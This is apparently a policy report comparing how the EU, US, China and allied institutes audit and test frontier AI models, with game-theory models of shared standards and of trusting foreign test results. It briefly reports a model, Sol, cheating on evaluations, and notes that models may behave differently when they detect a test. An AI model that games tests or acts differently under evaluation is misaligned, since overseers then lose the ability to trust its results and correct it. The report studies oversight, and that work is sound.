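European rules focus more on testing the model. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the use of third-party evaluators as a recommendation. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice go further and commit to using independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they search early and find nobody suitable. If they find nobody, they must account for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a developer from outside testing, so Europe has good reason to care how many competent ones exist.

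When the European Commission evaluates a model itself, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. This gives it evidence from evaluators the developer did not choose. None of the American arrangements compared here has an equivalent.

An Illinois audit could show the Commission that a developer had followed its procedures, and perhaps that it had reported the results honestly, but the Commission would still need evidence of what the model can do. A European evaluation, such as a test of hacking skill, would give Illinois little evidence of whether managers followed the safety plan.

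### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

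The accord covers the company's side of an audit fairly well but omits most of the rest. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord names no auditors, gives them no detailed technical standards and puts no federal agency in charge. It also has no penalties. Illinois could hardly designate the accord as a substitute for the state's own audit, because the accord sets no standard for reporting incidents.

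Audit firms quickly noticed the omission. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work in the industry, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry rules would benefit them. But price competition is a real danger when the company being audited is also the one paying.

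The companies have since accepted some deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports a White House statement that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls they will examine.

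Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and France's Mistral, have separately promised foreign governments that they will allow some independent testing under the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed the call, and nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it.

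### China's filing and security assessment

Chinese regulators rely much less on outside auditors. Before offering generative AI to the mainland public, a company may have to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. China's *Basic Safety Requirements* let it do the assessment itself or hire another organisation. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the two people in charge of the safety and legal assessments sign the report. Their signatures show who is responsible, but all three answer to the company.

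The Chinese regulator provides the independent check through its inspections and its power to hold up a launch. It publishes a list of registered services, so the public learns which ones passed but sees little of the evidence. To rely on this process, a European authority would have to trust the regulator directly, because there is usually no independent auditor whose work it could examine.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

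In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much closer form of outside scrutiny in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express, an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with an employee's access, including continuing access to training pipelines. The evaluator could test during training whether a model had crossed agreed risk thresholds. Checkpoints would take effect once the model showed specified dangerous capabilities.

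In a yearly audit, the auditor in Illinois may read about a training run many months after it ended, and sees whatever records the company kept. An embedded evaluator could watch the run and ask for a test before anyone outside the company used the model.

Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, but NPR described him only as interested in such a setup. The other signatories of the accord promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which is a weaker commitment because the outsider could visit only once a year.

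In mid-September, Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, the first in the field. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to large companies. The press releases did not address this possible conflict of interest.

Whether such an arrangement would count as independent depends on the state. Illinois forbids a "financial interest in the other party", which might cover only interests such as shares or loans. AB 1405 also covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, so Accenture would probably face closer scrutiny in California. Neither law applies to voluntary evaluation of this kind, but the example shows that two states could disagree about whether an auditor is independent before reviewing its report.

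Amodei's essay also supports blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead, and Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive consequences of Amodei's proposals along with their safety benefits. An evaluator with employee-level access would learn how a laboratory trains its best models, so neither country seems likely to admit one chosen by the other.

### What evaluators say about dependence

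Outside evaluators need AI companies' permission to see an unreleased model, and they say this weakens their position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies model capabilities, said evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

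OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work accordingly. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The public knows about SecureBio's limited access only because AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose their conditions and conflicts of interest, and SecureBio did so.

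An evaluator can depend on a company without receiving a fee. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its free use of computing power on the companies' products, give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. This does not show that METR softened a finding, and its unflattering report on Sol's cheating suggests it did not. But an evaluator that loses access after a harsh report cannot write the next one, and competing evaluators will notice that it lost access.

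Illinois and California both forbid audit fees that depend on the result, but this solves only part of the problem, because in both states the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Kokotajlo wants laws that require third-party evaluation and set how extensive it must be. Legislators could go further and have a public body assign the auditors. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, so it could in principle collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditor itself. This would require a new law and enough qualified firms to choose from.

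### The dispute over Chinese companies' auditors

The United States and China have spent years arguing over a similar question about company accounts. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors review some of a firm's audits without repeating them. They read the working papers, which record what the firm tested and found, to judge whether it had enough evidence for its opinion. Foreign firms that audit these companies must accept inspection too.

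China did not allow this for firms on the mainland. A 2009 regulation required working papers to stay in the country and put Chinese regulators in charge of on-site inspections. The revised Securities Law of March 2020 barred foreign regulators from directly gathering evidence in China and anyone there from sending securities records abroad without approval. Officials worried that the papers could contain state secrets. An audit firm in Shanghai therefore could not comply with both countries' laws, because American law required it to produce papers that Chinese law forbade it to hand over.

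American regulators first put pressure on the auditors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding papers. A judge ordered a six-month ban in 2014, but the firms appealed and settled a year later for $500,000 each. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request papers for particular investigations but not carry out inspections.

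The pressure moved to the companies after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed in April 2020 that employees had fabricated about $310 million in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later shortened the period to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the SEC began naming the affected companies, including Alibaba.

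The two governments reached an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB said it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting China, see complete working papers, keep the information it needed, and interview the firms' staff. The Chinese securities regulator emphasised that American inspectors would obtain the papers through Chinese authorities, whose officials would take part in the interviews. Each government could tell its public that it had protected its main interest. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which removed some of the most sensitive files from the negotiation.

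The PCAOB then tested the agreement, and its inspectors evidently had enough access to find faults and punish them. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They could read but not copy some sensitive material, such as personal data. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its determination, which removed the immediate threat of a trading ban. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. That November it fined three Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of $7.9 million, mostly over cheating in internal training exams at PwC.

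### Which conditions hold for AI

Some of the settlement's methods would work well for AI audits. Inspectors could read sensitive material on site without copying it, a condition the Illinois Act already lets developers impose on auditors. A foreign authority could inspect a sample of an auditor's files instead of auditing the developer again. AB 1405 would help because it requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. Governments could also exclude the most sensitive projects from inspection, as happened in effect when the state-owned companies left, though in AI those may be the projects that most need it.

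The United States and China have much less leverage over each other's AI developers. Chinese companies wanted American investors, and the 2020 law threatened to cut off that access by a known date. A Chinese AI developer, however, can release an open-weight model without a listing or office in the United States, and American developers mostly do not serve the mainland public. Neither government can therefore threaten the other's developers with a comparable loss. Washington's closest substitute is chip controls, which do not require developers to be audited.

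The PCAOB also had a mature profession to inspect. Accountants had argued for decades over what counts as sufficient evidence, so inspectors could call an audit deficient and explain why. Inspectors of AI audits would have no comparable standard. Scores vary so much with the harness and the treatment of cheating that two honest inspectors could disagree about the same file. The United States has no federal body with the PCAOB's powers over AI auditors, so it's unclear who would carry out inspections in Hong Kong.

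The files behind a frontier audit are also more sensitive than the working papers of a coffee chain, which contain little that would help a foreign military. They could describe how to train the model, how to defeat its safeguards or how it attacks computer networks. Redaction works when the sensitive details are incidental to the finding, as a customer's name is in a sales ledger, but in a test of hacking skill they are often the evidence.

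Delay is another obstacle. Ten years passed between the SEC's case and the 2022 agreement, and the first inspections took nine weeks to cover eight audits of accounts that were already closed. A developer may replace a frontier model within months. Inspectors who arrived a year later could still learn whether the auditor was competent, which would help in choosing future auditors, but they would be too late to affect the release.

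In 2022, the United States obtained the right to inspect Chinese auditors itself; it did not agree to rely on China's inspections. An equivalent settlement for AI would therefore fall well short of mutual recognition. Each government could check the other's auditors, but would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most closely guarded companies.

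## Network effects and the choice between one standard and several

A government that lets foreign inspectors read its companies' files makes a serious concession, so it needs a good reason to want a shared regime. Much of that reason is a network effect, which means that a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more users adopt it. A telephone that reaches a million people is more useful than one that reaches a hundred, and a regulator can do more with a test result if ten other countries have comparable ones. But a government that adopts somebody else's standard gives up control over the standard and has to change its own procedures. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly in computing and telephony, and a small game can model much of it.

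### The game in numbers

Suppose two blocs, A and B, have each written a standard for testing how well a model can hack. Each bloc gains g if both use the same standard, whichever one it is, and d if it uses its own. With g = 3 and d = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A uses B's standard | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

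If B insists on its own standard, A gets 3 by joining it and 2 by keeping its own, so A joins. B would do the same if A insisted. Once both use one standard, neither wants to leave. But each would prefer the shared standard to be its own, because the bloc whose standard is adopted gets 5 and the other gets 3.

That disagreement can prevent the blocs from adopting a common standard. If they choose simultaneously and without talking, the game also has an equilibrium in which each keeps its own standard with probability 5/6. They then fail to coordinate 72% of the time and average 2.5 each, less than either would have got by giving way at the start, so both would do better to talk first. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares standards committees, whose members negotiate before making irrevocable choices, with coordination that involves no explicit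 communication.

If d rises to 4, talking may not be enough, because each bloc then gets 4 by keeping its own standard and 3 by joining. *Adoption of Information Technology Under Network Effects* finds a similar pattern among technology buyers, who settle on one standard if they care more about compatibility than about individual fit and split if they care more about fit.

The split at d = 4 is still wasteful, because the blocs get 8 in total if they stay apart and would get 10 with a shared standard, 7 for one and 3 for the other. The bloc that gets 7 could pay the other any amount between 1 and 3, and both would be better off than if they stayed apart. Governments are unlikely to pay each other cash over test formats, but they could use A's standard for hacking tests and B's for biological ones, so that each averages 5. Separation gives the larger total only when d is more than twice g.

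### How an adapter can make a split last

In economics, an adapter is anything that lets evidence produced under one standard be used under another, usually at some cost or loss. For AI tests, it might be a table for converting scores or a report detailed enough for a second authority to recalculate the scores.

Suppose an adapter lets each bloc keep its own standard and still recover half of g, minus 0.2 for the adapter itself. With g = 3 and d = 2, a bloc that keeps its own standard now gets 2 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 3.3 instead of 2. Joining the other's standard still gives 3, so both blocs keep their own.

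| Share of g recovered | Payoff to each bloc apart | Combined payoff apart | Is joining better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 30% | 2.7 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 50% | 3.3 | 6.6 | No |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9 | No |

A common standard would be worth a total of 8 to the two blocs. If an adapter is poor, joining is still more attractive than staying separate. If it is excellent, staying separate is worth more than the common standard, because both blocs keep d and lose little of g. With these numbers, an adapter does harm when it recovers between 40% and about 73% of g, because the split then lasts even though a common standard would be worth more.

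Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that technology markets are often inefficient without converters, but that converters "can actually make matters worse". *The Economics of Networks* explains that some customers buy the inferior technology and a converter when they could have bought the better technology and enlarged its network. Other models are more favourable to converters. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* finds that competing companies will agree to supply cheap digital converters unless network effects are very large, and that this sometimes makes society better off.

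Whether an adapter does harm depends on what would have happened without it. The adapter in the example leaves A and B a combined 1.4 worse off if they were about to agree on one standard, and 2.6 better off if they were going to stay apart anyway. The United States and Europe might conceivably have agreed on a common test, but there is little sign of an agreement between the United States and China, so the objection to building an adapter between those two is weak.

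The example also assumes that the blocs are equally large, know each other's payoffs and choose only once. If they could make a lasting bargain to take turns, each would average 4, more than the 3.3 it gets with the adapter. But each would have to trust the other to keep the bargain, since a bloc that broke it could gain 0.3 until the other retaliated.

I also assume that each bloc pays for its own adapter. If one adapter serves both, the bloc that pays gets 3.3 and the other gets 3.5, so each has a reason to wait for the other to buy it. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi 1993) studies this kind of waiting when a new technology displaces an old one. In its model, users of the new technology arrive steadily, and a converter bought by either group helps both. When the old technology's users buy the converter, they wait twice as long as would be best for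 everyone, because they ignore the benefit to the new technology's users.

However, if the old technology starts with enough users, they can refuse to buy converters and leave that to the newcomers. In Choi's model, this continues even after the new network is larger. Similarly, a latecomer to AI testing might have to translate its results into the formats that earlier institutes use.

Authorities can also deliberately make conversion between regimes expensive. In Farrell and Saloner's 1992 model, a company that is the only supplier of one technology may do the same. A regulator that alone decides what counts as a valid conversion has similar power, and could require so many repeated tests that conversion saves nothing.

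### Why large networks resist compatibility

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models competing companies whose customers care how many other people use the same product. A customer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth on its own and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network of y users. The terms r and v(y) correspond loosely to d and g in the game.

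Customers in the model choose before they know how large each network will be, so their expectations can determine the outcome. If they all expect one company to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. With the same costs and tastes but different expectations, several companies might share the market equally. This gives standards bodies a reason to announce adopters before most governments have decided.

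Companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility because it would let smaller rivals offer customers the same network. Small companies tend to favour it, sometimes even when it does society more harm than good. A large company can block a common standard it would be part of, because every company that joins has to agree to it. A small company can build an adapter on its own, though the large company may sue to stop it.

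Katz and Shapiro also found that companies, even acting together, have too little incentive to make their products compatible, because customers receive some of the benefit. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the field similarly concludes that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, and it favours public policy that encourages compatibility. Governments have a similar incentive problem. A shared AI test might save a foreign developer money or make a third country safer, but the authority that has to change its rules receives neither benefit.

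A group can want too much compatibility if only its members share it. If two groups of companies make their products work together, outsiders may lose customers, and the members have no reason to consider that loss. Similarly, if allied governments adopted a common AI test, other countries' standards could have fewer potential users.

A worse problem is that the benefits of standardisation can keep an industry on an inferior standard when a better one exists. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that this cannot happen if companies have identical preferences and complete information, because each can switch knowing that the others will follow. With incomplete information, they may all wait for someone else to switch first. Two regulators could both prefer a new test and still keep using the old one because neither knows what the other thinks.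 Regular meetings between institutes help with this even when they produce no agreement. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) adds that such failures can last in markets with network effects, so time alone may not lead regulators to a common standard.

### Power and the choice of standard

The political scientist Stephen Krasner was more interested in who gains from coordination. He studied international communications, where all states were better off with common rules but could choose among many possible sets of rules. Many of the possible outcomes were on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The 5–3 and 3–5 outcomes in the game are both on it. Krasner found that the outcome states reached depended mainly on their relative bargaining power.

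States did not always agree on a common regime. They created regimes for allocating radio frequencies and for telecommunications, where no state could decide alone who got what. They created none for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth by satellite, where power was uneven and they disagreed on principles. The difference is partly physical, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, whereas a country can broadcast into its neighbour's territory without permission.

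Drezner, in *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, gives more weight to domestic politics. He argued in 2007 that effective global rules require agreement among the great powers, meaning the governments with the largest markets. Globalisation makes agreement more rewarding but does little to reduce adjustment costs, the costs of changing rules that people already depend on. In the game, a bloc that must spend 1.5 on new staff and laws nets only 1.5 from joining, so it keeps its own standard and gets 2.

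His example of rival standards is genetically modified crops. Farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups had a lot invested in existing rules and could not easily switch. The United States and the EU therefore kept different rules, promoted them in friendly international bodies, and split the rest of the world between them.

Frontier AI is a younger and more mobile industry than farming, so Drezner's theory would predict easier agreement. His account of the internet is probably the closer comparison. The United States and the EU agreed on technical management, where it was easy to adjust, and clashed over privacy and speech. AI rules also cover both technical and political questions. Changing how a developer counts operations on a sparse model would upset few voters, but the Chinese government will not let foreigners decide which political content is acceptable.

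Ann Florini, replying to Drezner, objected that he treated Europe and America as the only powers that mattered, when China and India would soon have to help make the rules. She was right about AI, though adding China to his theory mostly makes agreement harder. Her more damaging objection is that a state has no fixed interest, because companies and campaigners keep fighting over what it should pursue. In the game, d is a fixed number, but American policy on frontier models changed a good deal between President Biden's order and President Trump's.

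Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* applies this kind of reasoning to AI and describes four possible outcomes: separate local regimes, harmonisation, one jurisdiction imposing its rules on others, and full fragmentation. Local regimes can coexist with little harm when compliance is cheap and companies do not need much scale. Harmonisation becomes attractive when one country's refusal is very costly, as in merger control, where a single authority can block an international deal.

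In a shorter article from 2025, Lancieri and colleagues predicted "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and cooperate where they see real economic benefits. Events in 2026 fit the prediction reasonably well. Ten members of the International Network agreed on testing guidance in July, and the US government tightened its chip controls in November.

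### Which network effects AI oversight has

Katz and Shapiro distinguish three sources of network effects, and AI oversight has something like each of them. A telephone's usefulness depends directly on how many other people have one. A computer benefits indirectly from having more users, because popular machines attract more software. A common make of car is easier to get repaired.

A shared standard's direct network effect is to make results comparable. If two institutes run the same test in the same way, each can check the other's work and spot an unusual score. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that they would also have to use the same harness.

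The indirect network effect comes from shared software, which improves as more users find faults and write tests. UK AISI, for example, releases its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software. But a government can use Inspect without accepting any British results, so this benefit does little to unify regimes.

Auditing firms would find it easier to train specialists if one accreditation let them work in several markets. This network effect could be strong while evaluators are scarce, particularly in Europe, where a shortage can excuse developers from outside testing.

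Companies talk about lower compliance costs more than any other gain. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that separate AI regimes lead to duplicated assessments, inconsistent documents and high overheads, and that small and medium-sized companies suffer most. This is plausible for businesses that sell ordinary AI products. But frontier developers are few and rich, and they probably mind delay more than fees, because a second independent evaluation could hold up a release by weeks.

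Nobody appears to have measured these gains for frontier oversight, so any value for g is a guess. Some measurements would be simple. A developer could record how many staff hours it spends converting a European file into an American one. Two institutes could test the same model separately, exchange records, and report how much this reduces the difference in their scores.

For governments, g is probably often small. UK AISI can learn whether a model writes working malware even if no other country uses the same test, which makes testing more like Krasner's broadcasting than his radio frequencies. A government may not even need permission to test a rival's models. UK AISI tested China's Kimi K3, whose developer publishes its parameters, but it would need cooperation to test a closed or unreleased Chinese model.

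Network effects also tend to weaken as a network grows. Katz and Shapiro assume that each new user adds less value than the one before. If that holds here, the International Network's ten members already get much of the benefit of shared methods, and an eleventh would add little to the software or the pool of auditors. China is a partial exception because it builds frontier models and would bring information that another small institute could not.

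Separate tests also have some value. If every government used the same test harness and it had a flaw, they would all make the same mistake. This is a reason to keep several methods, though governments could do that within one regime by agreeing to accept results from any of them.

### WAPI and Wi-Fi

In 2003, China tried to establish its own wireless security standard against a strong network effect. The standard, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), sets out how a device and a wireless network check each other's identity and encrypt their traffic. Wi-Fi used security methods from the IEEE, a US-based engineering association. Researchers had already shown how to break its original method, WEP, so China had a sound technical reason to want something better.

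The Chinese government also had industrial reasons for WAPI. It planned to make the standard compulsory for wireless equipment sold in China, with a final deadline of 1 June 2004. It kept the encryption algorithm secret and gave it only to selected Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have to work with these companies, some of them potential competitors, and share technical details of their own products.

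Intel refused and said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China at the deadline. The US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative objected in a joint letter to Beijing. In April 2004, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely and to take WAPI to international standards bodies.

By then WAPI was losing its technical advantage. In June 2004 the IEEE approved a much stronger security method, 802.11i, better known as WPA2. China submitted WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization and published the secret algorithm in early 2006. National standards bodies still rejected WAPI that year and approved 802.11i. China complained that the process had been unfair.

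The government still controlled which phones could go on sale. Regulators would not approve phones with ordinary Wi-Fi, so the first iPhone that China Unicom sold, in 2009, came without it. Regulators then began to approve phones with Wi-Fi as long as the phones also supported WAPI, and Unicom started selling an iPhone with both in 2010.

Wi-Fi's large installed base and American trade pressure decided the dispute in 2004. Chinese computer makers needed chips that worked abroad, and few foreign companies had anything to gain from WAPI. The secret algorithm gave Chinese companies control over the only route to compatibility, much as in Farrell and Saloner's model of a sole supplier, but it also made foreigners less willing to adopt the standard.

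The later compromise partly supports the adapter result. Once manufacturers could cheaply put both methods in one phone, China could keep its requirement without cutting its users off from Wi-Fi. But most people kept using Wi-Fi, so WAPI survived mainly as an extra feature. The two-bloc game leaves out users' choices because it treats each country as a single player. An AI standard would face less pressure from users, who rarely choose which safety test a developer runs.

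### Mobile phones from 3G to 4G

Mobile networks already used different standards by the time engineers designed the third generation, or 3G. Europe used a second-generation system called GSM, while many American operators used CDMA, developed by the American company Qualcomm. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had hoped for one worldwide 3G standard, but in 2000 it approved a family of five radio systems.

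Three of them competed for most of the market. W-CDMA had support in Europe and Japan and let GSM operators reuse much of their core networks. CDMA2000 offered CDMA operators a similar upgrade. China backed TD-SCDMA, which gave Chinese companies a larger share of the patents and some bargaining power over foreign royalties. Operators therefore had a high d. In 2009 the Chinese government licensed one operator for each system and gave TD-SCDMA to the largest, China Mobile, which then struggled to get good handsets.

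The split narrowed with the fourth generation. Verizon Wireless, a leading CDMA operator in the United States, announced in 2007 that it would adopt LTE, which came from the standards group responsible for W-CDMA. Vodafone, which owned a large minority stake in Verizon Wireless, already used GSM. Qualcomm abandoned its own successor to CDMA2000 in 2008 and supported LTE. China Mobile kept some of what it wanted, because LTE included a version called TD-LTE that, like TD-SCDMA, sent and received on the same frequencies at different times. The two versions of LTE were similar enough for one chip to support both. Another rival, WiMAX, lost its main American backers over the next few years.

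Timing was a major reason for this outcome. Operators had to buy new radio equipment for 4G whichever standard they chose, so their old systems gave them less reason to keep separate standards. In the game, this corresponds to a lower d. The GSM side also had more users worldwide, so joining it was likely to bring cheaper phones and easier roaming. Including TD-LTE helped because China could join a common standard and keep part of its d.

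Phones that worked on several 3G systems had served as adapters for years. As the theory predicts, they made the split easier to tolerate, but they did not make it permanent. With g = 3 and the adapter from the example, joining becomes the better choice again once d falls below 1.7.

Mobile operators' customers wanted cheap phones that they could travel with. AI regulators face no comparable pressure, but they may soon have a similar opportunity to adopt a common standard. The International Network has yet to agree on guidance for agent tests, and authorities have had little time to settle on how to run them. A common standard would be easiest to adopt now, because within a few years each authority will have trained staff, built test environments and collected results that it does not want to discard.

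## When one government trusts another's results

A common standard for agent tests would make results easier to compare, but each authority would still have to decide whether to trust a passing result from abroad or pay to test the model again.

### The acceptance model

Suppose 5% of the models that reach a foreign tester are unsafe. The test misses 10% of those and never fails a safe model. Out of 1,000 models, 950 are safe and pass, while 50 are unsafe, and 5 of those pass too. When an authority sees that a model has passed, the chance that it is unsafe is therefore 5 in 955, or about 0.5%.

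Now suppose the authority thinks the tester automatically passes half of the models from favoured firms, whatever the test finds. Of 50 unsafe models from these firms, 25 pass automatically and the test misses 2.5 of the other 25. The chance that a model that passes is unsafe rises to 27.5 in 977.5, or about 2.8%.

In this example, letting an unsafe model into the country is a loss of 1,000, in any unit. A retest is a loss of 15, including the delay, and catches 90% of the unsafe models that passed the first test. The expected loss that a retest prevents is the chance that the model is unsafe, times 0.9, times 1,000.

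| How often the tester is thought to wave the firm through | Chance of an unsafe model after a pass | Expected saving from a retest | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5% | 4.7 | Accept |
| A quarter of the time | 1.7% | 15.1 | Almost a toss-up |
| Half the time | 2.8% | 25 | Retest |
| Always | 5% | 45 | Retest |

An authority decides whether to accept a foreign tester's results based on what it believes about the tester, so it will retest models that even an honest tester has passed if it suspects favouritism. Suspicion can also vary by company. The European AI Office might accept CAISI's pass for a small start-up but retest a model from a firm with close ties to the White House.

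A failing result from a foreign tester is easier to accept, because only unsafe AI systems fail in this model. In practice, a tester might be harsh on its country's competitors. CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and Chinese officials would presumably discount it for that reason.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the tests make independent errors, so an unsafe model missed by the first test is no harder for the second to catch. If both authorities use the same test and it misses exactly the same models each time, a retest after an honest pass saves nothing. A retest after a suspect pass still saves about 23, because most of the unsafe models that got through were never really tested. Sharing a test therefore makes retesting useless for catching honest mistakes but only slightly less useful for catching favouritism.

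The other is the size of the loss. If the loss is above about 3,200, even a model that the honest tester has passed is worth retesting. If a retest cost $1 million, the break-even loss would be about $212 million, and a single large cyberattack can do more damage than that. A government that takes catastrophic risk seriously may decide to retest every frontier model, however much it trusts the first tester. It would decide the same at the original loss of 1,000 if it thought more than about one model in seven was unsafe.

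Some checks cost less than a full retest. Suppose a review of the tester's records costs 3 and catches half of the unsafe models. After a suspect pass, the review saves 14, for a net gain of 11, slightly more than the retest's 10. But a tester willing to pass a firm without proper scrutiny might also alter the records.

### Why a good record builds trust slowly

An authority could retest every pass for a few years and stop once it trusted the foreign tester, but there are too few frontier models for this to work well. Each retest has about a 0.5% chance of exposing an unsafe model if the tester is honest, and about a 2.5% chance if it waves firms through half the time. Twenty retests would expose no unsafe models 91% of the time with the honest tester and 60% of the time with the biased one. An authority that initially considered the two equally likely would then be only about 60% confident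 that the tester was honest.

Laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it already knows. An AI authority could do something similar by training a dangerous skill into a model and seeing whether the foreign tester finds it. This would be a good check of competence but would reveal little about favouritism, because the tester has no reason to protect a model that belongs to no company.

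Evidence about a tester's favouritism has to come from the institution itself. A foreign authority would want to know who appoints the tester's director, who sees results before publication, and whether the tester has ever embarrassed a large domestic company, as METR did with its report on Sol's cheating.

### Secrets and limited access

Some tests are valid only if their questions stay secret, so a foreign authority may receive a score without seeing the questions or knowing how hard they were. Its experts could read a sample of the questions on the tester's premises, as American inspectors did with sensitive Chinese audit papers.

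Test results can also reveal military capability. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified cyber benchmark. If the government published the pass mark, rivals would learn which attacks the NSA considers serious. If it published a detailed result for one model, they would learn what the United States could do with that model. Governments therefore have the strongest reason to withhold the results that other governments would most like to see.

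Limited access to a model's weights also makes results harder to trust. An outside tester usually sends prompts to the developer's servers and reads the answers, so it cannot confirm that the company will sell the same model with the same filters. Two authorities could check that they had tested the same weights, without either holding a copy, by comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. Somebody would still have to be in the data centre to confirm that the hash came from the weights that were running. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a complete and honest record can mislead the authority that receives it.

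Direct access to the weights would let a tester tune the model to help elicit its capabilities, but anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. Without that access, a tester has to accept many of the developer's claims unverified, much as Chinese buyers must rely on Nvidia's word about whether its chips contain back doors.

### Access between allies

CAISI and UK AISI probably work together more closely than any other two national testers. In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed to develop tests together and exchange staff. Later that year the two institutes, then under earlier names, tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They published joint reports on both models, covering their biological, cyber and software skills.

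The developers gave them this access voluntarily, and some of it went well beyond what customers get. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had shown safeguards still in development to UK AISI and switched off some protections so that the institute could test the rest.

The two institutes pooled evidence more than they recognised each other's results. Each ran its own tests and could compare findings with the other. Neither country requires a licence to release a model, so neither has had to accept a foreign pass in place of a domestic one. The two governments have also shared intelligence for decades, which makes military secrets less of an obstacle. It is hard to say how far the arrangement would extend to a less trusted partner.

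Even close allies depend on the US government for access to American models. In June 2026, it required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the company's models. A restriction based on nationality also applies to British government testers unless it includes an exception. An institute that had planned its work around early access could therefore lose it suddenly, even with the developer's permission. Because the federal framework is unpublished, it is also unclear whether developers can share models with foreign governments.

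Losing access changes the authority's decision. Suppose admitting a model is worth 20 to the country, but the authority doubts the model's pass from a foreign evaluation. With a retest, the cost and remaining risk total about 18, so the country is slightly better off admitting the model if it passes. Without a retest, the expected loss from admitting it is 28, so the country does better to refuse. A restriction meant to protect an American model could therefore shut its developer out of a foreign market.

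Physical access could shrink too. On 20 November 2026 Trump said his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If that became policy and the weights stayed in the United States, foreign testers would have to travel there or work over a connection the developer controls.

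### The US–China dialogue from May to December 2026

American and Chinese officials were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models by May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he did not think there would be such talks if China were ahead in the technology. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he wanted to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then take them to the rest of the world. A Chinese official who read this would reasonably expect any common test to be American. In the two-bloc game, that outcome gives payoffs of 3 to China and 5 to the United States.

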